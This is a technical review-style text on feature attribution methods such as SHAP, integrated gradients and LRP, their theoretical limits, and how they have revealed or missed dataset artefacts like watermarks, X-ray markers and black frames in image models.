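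Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional version is a mistake. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes a person's age or credit history in the real world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input and leaving the others alone. For example, typing 70 into the age field does not lengthen anyone's credit history. The interventional version measures effects this way. They also found its scores more accurate on linear models, but they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. That is the interventional formula for a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

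Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set the top-ranked features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one spreads credit to features that have little or no effect on the model's predictions. The conditional version did better at finding which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. That test used a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest.

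In Chen and colleagues' most relevant example for bias, a model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. BMI's interventional score was 0, but its conditional score was nonzero because BMI correlates with the features the model uses. They suggest that conditional scores could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute its developers left out, though they add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

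In such a case, a conditional score detects something closer to disparity than to reliance. Suppose x2 records which of two groups a person belongs to, and the model's only input is x1. The conditional score of x2 differs between the groups by exactly half the gap in their average outputs, which for yes-or-no decisions is half the demographic parity gap. The score is the same whether x1 is a sound measure of creditworthiness or a proxy that someone chose in order to exclude people. The interventional score of x2 is 0 in both cases, so an auditor who relies on it has to notice the high score of x1 and find out separately what x1 correlates with.

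One drawback of the interventional version is that its artificial inputs include impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 40-year credit history. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues that it also removes the model from its context, which makes it unhelpful for assessing the model's effect on real populations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version based on a causal diagram of the real-world features. In the lender's case, age would score r·x2/2 if getting older lengthens credit histories, and 0 if a common cause explains the whole correlation. The auditor then has to defend the diagram as well as the score. The choice of version remains controversial, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness test on US census data with both the interventional and the conditional version.

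### Features that help a model without predicting the label

A feature that carries no information about the label on its own can also improve a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital measures the brightness of a lung in an X-ray, x1 = s + d, where s is the disease signal (and the label) and d is the scanner's exposure, which varies at random, independently of s. A corner of the image outside the body has brightness x2 = d. The best model subtracts x2 to remove the effect of exposure, which gives f = x1 − x2 = s. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable.

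For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With a reference of zero, interventional SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input all give the lung +3 and the corner −2. These scores correctly show that the model depends on the corner, but they are misleading about the data. Someone looking for artefacts might wrongly conclude that the corner contains a hospital tag that predicts disease.

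Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores of many methods for a more general case, where the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations σ1 and σ2. The best linear model weights the features in the ratio 1 to −cσ1/σ2, so any correlation gives the suppressor a non-zero weight. LIME's scores are roughly proportional to these weights. When cσ1/σ2 is above 2, the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not exclude it. Conditional SHAP also gives suppressors credit. In the X-ray example, it gives the corner a score of ½(s − E[s | x1]), half of what the corner adds to the evidence from the lung.

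Some methods give the suppressor a score of 0. The "pattern" approach uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which for the corner is Cov(d, s) = 0. But it gives age a score of r in the lender's model, although that model ignores age. No method can give both a non-zero score to every feature the model uses and a score of 0 to every feature unrelated to the label, because the model uses the corner, which is unrelated to the label.

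Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by their definition the corner's score is an error. This definition suits someone studying the data, but an auditor of the model should want to know about the corner, because a new scanner that blacks it out would change the output from s to s + d.

A protected attribute can also be a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use such an attribute only to remove variance related to it from other features. Suppose a test understates one group's ability by 10 points and the model adds the points back. The group marker gets a large attribution score, but deleting it would restore the test's unfairness. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that if a model uses an image watermark only as a suppressor, "correcting" the model is unnecessary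 and may make it less accurate.

An auditor can usually tell an artefact from a pure suppressor by checking whether the feature alone predicts the label in the training data, since only the artefact does. Real suppressors may carry a little information about the label, which makes them harder to distinguish from artefacts. It is also unclear how common suppressors are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME, LRP and several other methods all gave weight to suppressors in simulated data, but says that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate. The proofs by Wilming and colleagues cover only a linear model with two features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce suppressor scores in more complex models.

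### When retraining changes the ranking

If income and postcode are closely correlated and predict repayment equally well, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and the next a model that relies mainly on postcode. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of the following properties:

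- Faithful: it agrees with the scores of each model.
- Stable: it is the same for every trained model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order.

A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful to every model if the features' order differs between models. Suppose income scores above postcode in one model and below it in another. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one model. Conditional SHAP has the same problem if the two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal diagram.

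Caraker and colleagues conclude that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination is no more reliable than a coin flip when the proxy is correlated with another feature of similar importance, but the randomness comes from training the model. If the first model relies on income and a retrained one relies on postcode, SHAP scores that show this are correct for both models. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models, but the average describes the training procedure better than it describes any one model. If a lender's deployed model relies only on postcode, the average could still show income and postcode as equally important.

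The result matters most to an auditor who examines a retrained copy, or to a lender that retrains its model regularly. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. When the correlation was 0.9 and the effects differed by 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one of the group's experiments and 0% in another.

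### Questions that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot settle

SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear and complete, though in a different sense of "complete" from the one above. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores with these two properties can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model.

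The questions concern how the output for one input changes when one feature moves within a limited range, xj ± δ, and the others stay the same. Examples are whether a higher income would raise or lower this applicant's chances, and whether changing the pixels of a watermark would change the diagnosis. The theorem's two main assumptions are that some of the reference data lie outside the range, and that the type of model can combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition.

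In the simplest case, with one feature and a reference of 0, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(0). For an applicant at x = 1, a model that outputs 0 everywhere gives a score of 0. So does a model that outputs 10(x − 1) near x = 1 and bends back to reach 0 at x = 0, although it is highly sensitive to small changes in x near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features, showing that whatever a model does near the input, changing it elsewhere can produce any score.

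They express the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores. Its sensitivity is the chance that it flags a model whose output depends on the feature within the range, and its specificity is the chance that it clears a model whose output does not, both in the worst case. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip already achieves equality. Caraker and colleagues describe this as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both.

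A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether the problem occurs in ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods worked for inferring how a model responds when a feature changes by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which are not complete and use only the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

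Bias audits often involve a bigger change, such as switching the applicant to the other group. The theorem does not cover a yes-or-no group marker, because it assumes features that can take more than a few values, but a score of 0 can still mislead. Suppose a model grants loans only to applicants who have either merit or the marker, but not both. For an applicant with both and a reference with neither, SHAP gives the marker a score of 0, because adding the marker before merit raises the output by 1, adding it after merit lowers the output by 1, and SHAP averages the two. Yet this applicant would get the loan without the marker.

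Some approaches do work. The scores are reliable for linear models, and the gradient for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a rate L, then trying n random values of one feature within a distance δ detects an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and never flags a model that ignores the feature. With L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and reaches about 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels. An auditor who already suspects a single yes-or-no marker needs only one extra run per applicant.

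Newer work gives up one or both properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and builds scores from functions that are 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, and adding the same constant to all its scores changes nothing. The theorem does not apply to such methods, but that alone is not evidence that they give correct answers to these questions.

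### Why some LRP rules barely depend on the later layers

Some versions of LRP have a problem with how they pass relevance back through a network. Under the z-plus rule, which follows only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

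Imagine a network with two neurons per layer, where each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the matching neuron below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, (1, 0), it becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and (0.506, 0.494) after four. If it starts on the second neuron, it becomes (0.494, 0.506) after four layers, so it is hard to tell where the relevance came from.

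In a real network the starting vector depends on the last layers, which determine the class, but software usually rescales the final map for display, so almost no information about the class remains. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were nearly identical. Such a map could highlight a hospital tag that the early layers detect but the last layer ignores, which would be a false alarm.

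Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by sending pairs of random vectors backwards through two standard image networks and comparing the directions of the resulting vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for the z-plus rule, for deep Taylor decomposition and for the most common alpha-beta rule that also includes negative contributions. The basic LRP rule did not have this problem, because in ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient × input. A popular combination uses the basic rule in the final layers and an alpha-beta rule in the rest. With this combination, the final layers of one of the networks could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change which details stood out within them.

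DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method in their tests that remained sensitive to the later layers. It tracks positive and negative contributions, and a negative weight turns one into the other. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as the theory predicts. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients avoid the problem because they use either the model's outputs or its actual gradient.

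*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes the evidence from a related test, in which researchers randomise a network's later layers and check whether the map changes. According to Zheng, Sang and Xu's summary of the objection in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), randomising those layers tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so strongly active features still contribute strongly. An unchanged map is therefore weaker evidence against the attribution method than it seems. The objection does not account for the cat and dog maps, though, because that comparison does not alter the network.

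Zheng and colleagues explain the insensitivity differently. They argue that rules which discard negative terms produce maps that resemble the input, and prove that this happens in a wide network with one hidden layer even when its weights are random. In their view, the map represents the input information the network uses. But if the map from a network with random weights resembles the X-ray, it will include the tag, even though the network has not learned to rely on anything.

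Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may be harmless when simple local patterns decide the answer and the image contains no evidence against it, as with signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When one of these rules highlights a tag, an auditor can recompute the map for a different class. If the tag is highlighted just as strongly, the map is no evidence that the model uses the tag for the diagnosis.

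## Biases that explanations have found in real datasets

Some LRP rules produce maps that barely depend on a network's later layers, but LRP also led to the best-known discovery of an unsuspected bias. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that are right for the wrong reason, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but took its answers from the questioner's reactions.

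One model was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns of light and dark as a list of numbers and applies a linear formula to them. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

The two models' heatmaps, which show the LRP scores as colours on the photograph, looked very different. The network's scores were highest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the classifier's scores were highest on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the pictures came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark. Neither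 the benchmark's organisers nor its users noticed the watermarks for years.

To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. The classifier also labelled a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto its picture. Across the test pictures, the classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

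The edits are especially important for the conclusion about the network, because its heatmaps came from the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1, one of the rules that Sixt and colleagues found to be nearly insensitive to later layers. A heatmap centred on the horse is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the horse, while an output that stays the same without the tag is much better evidence that it did not rely on the tag.

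The tag was an artefact of the dataset, but a model did not have to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the classifier used it partly because it describes eight regions of each picture separately, which makes it easy to learn what tends to be in a corner. The comparison with the network does not isolate the effect of the model's design, because the network had also seen many more animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, and had trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one.

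### Searching many heatmaps at once

A person can find a tag this way only by looking at the right heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, for example 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix W, where wij is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.
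4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of eigenvalues at or near 0, before a sudden jump, indicates the number of groups.
5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and have a person look at examples from each.

Suppose there are four heatmaps, two centred on a horse and two on a tag, and each is linked only to its partner. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 connects the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second one still reveals the two groups. (In practice SpRAy uses a rescaled version of L, so that classes of different sizes are comparable.)

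SpRAy found four groups among the explanations of the Fisher-vector classifier's horse predictions: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the hurdles of a riding competition. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate out those with the tag, which covers very few pixels.

SpRAy also found an artefact in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. Some of its aeroplane heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced a smooth blue strip. The researchers had missed the artefact when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

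The researchers tested this suspicion by changing the padding. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain padding in a suitable colour raised the score. Inspecting the original photographs could not have revealed the strips of padding, because the researchers added them when preparing the pictures for the network. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane.

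### Black frames in skin-lesion images

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the scores are high, without considering what the image shows there. An unusual structure at the bottom of a mole and a ruler at the bottom of the picture can therefore produce similar heatmaps. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2021) ran into this problem in *Towards Explainable Classifiers Using the Counterfactual Approach*, with a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Many pictures of skin lesions have a black frame, depending on the instrument that took them. Grouping the heatmaps alone put pictures with black frames in every group.

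They then compressed each picture to 10 numbers and its heatmap to 20, and grouped the pictures by these 30 numbers. One of the four groups consisted mostly of pictures with black frames, and another had many pictures with rulers. But pictures can be grouped together because they look alike, whatever the model does with them, so the groups could only suggest possible biases.

Frames and rulers are hard to remove convincingly from pictures, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues added them instead. For comparison, they also added red circles, which do not occur in the datasets. The table gives the average change in the model's prediction, in percentage points.

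| Added to the picture | Malignant lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The frame changed the model's prediction from benign to malignant for 197 of 884 benign lesions (22%). Rulers had no more effect on average than red circles, although a few predictions moved by about 20 points. The grouping had therefore been useful for frames but mostly misleading for rulers, and the heatmaps alone could not have shown this difference.

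Comparing the frame with a small circle is not ideal, because the frame covers far more of the picture and any large border might have shifted the predictions somewhat. A frame of the same size in another colour would have been a better control.

The test also measures only the model's reliance, so checking the dataset for a skew would require counting the frames among benign and malignant lesions. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe an experiment that had already found evidence of a skew. Bissoto and colleagues covered every lesion in a widely used dataset with a black shape and trained a new network on what remained. It still reached an AUC above 73%, only about ten points below the result with the lesions visible. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.) Replacing the shapes with plain boxes, which hide the lesion's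 outline, made almost no difference. The experiment showed without an explanation method that the surroundings predicted the diagnosis, but it did not identify which part of the surroundings was responsible.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had often taken the positive and negative cases from different collections, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. They used 408 positive X-rays, mainly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

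To find the cause of the drop in accuracy, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages the scores over many reference images, in this case COVID-negative X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image.

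They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network learns from the two collections, so its changes show how the data differ, whether or not the diagnostic model uses those differences. It altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The diagnostic model reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so it must have used at least some of the changed features.

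Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the log odds by 6.57. As a control, the researchers moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. This control makes the test stricter than the one with black frames, because it rules out that any edit of that size would have a similar effect.

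The models' main fault came from how the teams had assembled their data. Matching the location of positive and negative cases is not enough to fix this, because DeGrave and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they trained on cases from the same Spanish region. Good performance at a new hospital does not show that a model is sound either. Shoulder position, for example, also differed between the two Spanish collections, so a model could use it there. According to Imaging Technology News, hospitals had installed at least one of the affected models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for diagnosis.

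A simpler test is to cover the relevant part of the image. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes how Haynes and colleagues hid the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models performed just as well. This shows that these models don't need to see the lungs, and a heatmap can then help identify what they use instead.

### Models trained without labels

Many image models now start from a general-purpose model that learned without task labels, for example by matching pictures with captions. This general-purpose model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those lists. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for biases already present in the general-purpose model before anyone chooses a diagnosis or an object to detect.

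There is no class score to explain at this stage, so they explained why the model treats two pictures as similar. The similarity is the sum of Φk(x)Φk(x′) over all the numbers k in the lists. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on each of these numbers for both pictures. It then scores every pair of patches, with i in the first picture and j in the second:

Rij = Σk LRPi(Φk(x)) × LRPj(Φk(x′))

An explanation of PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, showed that it treated two COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% (10 of 25) of the COVID-negative X-rays in the collection that supplied the positive cases. The 40% figure is imprecise because the sample is so small.

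The evidence is stronger for CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, because two independent tests confirmed the BiLRP heatmap. The heatmap showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues first inserted the logo into every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. This raised accuracy with the logo to 85.0% without lowering accuracy on the original pictures.

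In pictures of fish, several models responded to the people holding the fish. The BarlowTwins model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a balanced set of pictures that all contained people. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with labels fell by only two percentage points.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these biases mostly to the learning methods. Matching pictures to captions rewards a model for reading any text in the picture, and BarlowTwins learns from random crops, in which a person in the middle is easy to recognise. The truck results support this explanation, since the logo barely affected the other models, although CLIP was also trained on different data. The X-ray case clearly involves a skewed dataset. One collection supplied 440 training images, of which 272 were positive, and the other supplied 2,552, of which none were.

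A detector of manufacturing defects is a clearer example of a fault in the model. It compares each photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of flawless products. LRP showed that part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to resizing software that smooths out this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. Adding a blur filter to the model largely solved the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had already blamed the design of such detectors more than their data.

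### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

In the more recent *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 990 brain scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans first, which leaves a sharp outline around the brain. Removing the skull raised the average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%, and LRP heatmaps were brightest along the outline. It is debatable whether this outline is an artefact at all.

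The heatmaps were computed with the z-plus rule, so they may show strong edges that the early layers detect even if later layers don't use them. Tinauer and colleagues therefore also trained networks on scans converted to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue. Accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the brightness threshold.

These results show that shape is enough to reach that accuracy. The original network may still have used texture, because the black-and-white scans were given to newly trained networks, and more than one rule can fit the same data. Feeding altered scans to the original network would have tested this more directly.

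The brain's outline carries real medical information, because brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease and doctors use brain volume to help diagnose it. Tinauer and colleagues call the outline a shortcut, but unlike a copyright tag, it might still predict the disease in a new hospital if that hospital's software removes the skull in the same way. The heatmap does not show whether a network should use the outline.

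### What case reports leave out

These cases are all successes, and researchers rarely publish papers about heatmaps that revealed nothing. Five published discoveries could come from a method that found five of six hidden artefacts or five of five hundred. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites five earlier works for its statement that models that rely on spurious correlations are common in safety-critical medical tasks, but examples don't establish how common they are. Samek and Müller also include among the successes the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, although its makers had created that bias on purpose.

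The few recorded misses were found because a second method detected what the first had missed, as with the blue strips around aeroplanes and the black frames around moles. An artefact that every method misses goes unreported. Small, bright artefacts that always appear in the same place are probably overrepresented among those reported, because they are easy to see on a heatmap.

False alarms are also hard to count because many studies don't test whether the model relies on what the heatmap highlights. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that heatmaps highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, and describes this as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts. The rulers in the skin-lesion pictures looked just as suspicious until researchers tested them. *Feature salience* claims that explanations respond more to how conspicuous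 a feature is than to how informative it is for the task. If so, a bright tag on a dark X-ray could get high scores just because it stands out.

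## Experiments that plant artefacts in images

A tag planted in an image may get high attribution scores only because it stands out. Researchers can check for this by running the same tagged images through a model that relies on the tag and one that ignores it. Some planted-bias experiments leave out the second model, so their results show little about false alarms, where a method flags a tag that the model ignores.

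### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared 15 attribution methods on a network that tells birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

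The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch and is 1 for identical images. They also used an adjusted ideal, which multiplies the ideal heatmap by the method's heatmap of the background without an animal. The table shows the average scores of some of the methods over 190 pictures.

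| Method | Similarity to the ideal | Similarity to the adjusted ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of a picture, ranks last in the table against one ideal and first against the other. The adjusted ideal comes partly from the method under test, so a high score against it may mainly show that the method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. The plain ideal is fairer, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, which supports the researchers' conclusion that most methods pick up the background. The gaps between LIME, Kernel SHAP and LRP are too small to rank them, given standard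 errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

This test may penalise correct heatmaps. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from either the background or the animal alone. If a network uses both, a correct heatmap highlights both, but the test would count the highlighting on the animal as an error.

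The published results for this bias also don't include tests on a network that ignores the background, so they give no false-alarm rate. This omission matters most for the LRP version with mixed rules. In another test from the same study, Adebayo and colleagues reset the upper layers of an image network to random values, and this version's heatmaps hardly changed. It may therefore highlight bamboo because bamboo has strong edges, regardless of how the network uses them.

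The researchers also flipped 10% of the labels at random. They compared heatmaps of the same mislabelled training picture from two networks, one trained on the wrong label and one on the right label. The two heatmaps were very similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Heatmaps were little help in finding wrong labels, perhaps because a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture. The lender's unfair refusals are also wrong labels, but unlike the random errors, they follow a pattern that a model can learn.

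### Making the artefact the only clue

Zhou and colleagues removed every other clue to be certain that a network uses an artefact. They collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species from Flickr and trained networks to tell pairs of similar species apart. They kept each picture's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so a network that uses only the original picture has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the bird gives no information about them. They then added an artefact to every picture with one of the two new labels. A network that gets more than 95% of 200 test pictures right must be using the artefact, because the chance of guessing that well is below one in 10^40.

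The experiments used five artefacts: a text watermark, blur around the edges of the picture, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels. A correct heatmap would put all its attribution in the region where the artefact can appear. In a random heatmap, that region's share of the attribution would equal its share of the picture's area.

Of 100 networks, 70 passed the 95% mark. SHAP did best on these, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture. The other 31% went to parts that could not have helped the network. LIME, the gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies) and Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer) did worse. No method came consistently close to 100%, and SHAP's success depended heavily on the artefact.

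The SHAP version here was GradientSHAP, which estimates the scores from gradients and is much the same as the expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues used Kernel SHAP in their 2020 study. GradientSHAP's lead may not hold for Kernel SHAP, because different estimators gave very different errors on the hand-built networks of Lee and colleagues.

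The heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can classify a picture by the lack of a watermark, and a correct heatmap would then highlight the empty area where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks detect the watermark and default to the other label when it is missing. They also note that LIME, which hides parts of a picture, can easily remove a watermark but can't easily add one. For pictures without the watermark, the heatmaps could therefore mislead an auditor about what determined the label.

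The researchers then varied how visible the artefacts were, for instance by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. The networks relied on the watermark in every case, so its share of the attribution should have stayed the same. With SHAP, however, that share rose with the font size, so SHAP worked best on the watermarks that a person would be most likely to notice without it. No other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend.

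A network in practice will usually combine an artefact with real evidence. To imitate this, the researchers raised r from 0.5 to 1, which makes the bird more and more informative. They used the Shapley value to work out how much credit the artefact should get. The two players are the artefact and the rest of the picture, and the winnings are the network's accuracy. A perfect network has an accuracy of 0.5 with neither, 1 with the artefact, 1 with both, and at most r with only the rest of the picture. The artefact's value is then at least

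½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

The total attribution is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, the artefact should get at least 70%.

Across 120 networks, SHAP's attribution to watermarks clearly fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient stayed near the predicted range only for pictures with the watermark. For the other artefacts, even SHAP did not follow the pattern. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying, because SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. But SHAP need not agree exactly with their standard, because it divides up the network's output for one picture, while the standard divides up the network's accuracy over many pictures.

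They recommend that developers do a "dry run" before auditing the real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known artefact and checking that their explanation method highlights it. This takes little effort compared with the harm a missed bias could do, but it only covers artefacts that someone has thought of.

### Balls and apple trees

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) got more favourable results in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*. They made one skewed dataset by adding a ball, at a random position, to every picture of a cat but to no picture of a dog. In another, apples always appeared in front of apple trees, while four other fruits appeared on various backgrounds. They trained EfficientNet and MobileNet networks on each dataset and, for comparison, on a version without the skew. The networks trained on the skewed data lost 17 to 25 percentage points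 of accuracy on pictures without the skew, so they did rely on the ball or the trees.

The researchers tested integrated gradients, epsilon-rule LRP, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a gradient-free variant of Grad-CAM. For the pictures of cats with balls, they measured the share of attribution that fell on each object.

| Share of attribution | Sound networks | Networks that rely on the ball |
|---|---|---|
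| On the cat | 70–90% | 20–50% |
| On the ball | about 5–10% | 30–80% |

The increase for the ball was statistically significant for every method and both types of network. This is stronger evidence than similarity to an ideal map, because the pictures were the same for all the networks. A method that only highlights conspicuous objects would therefore have highlighted the ball for the sound networks too.

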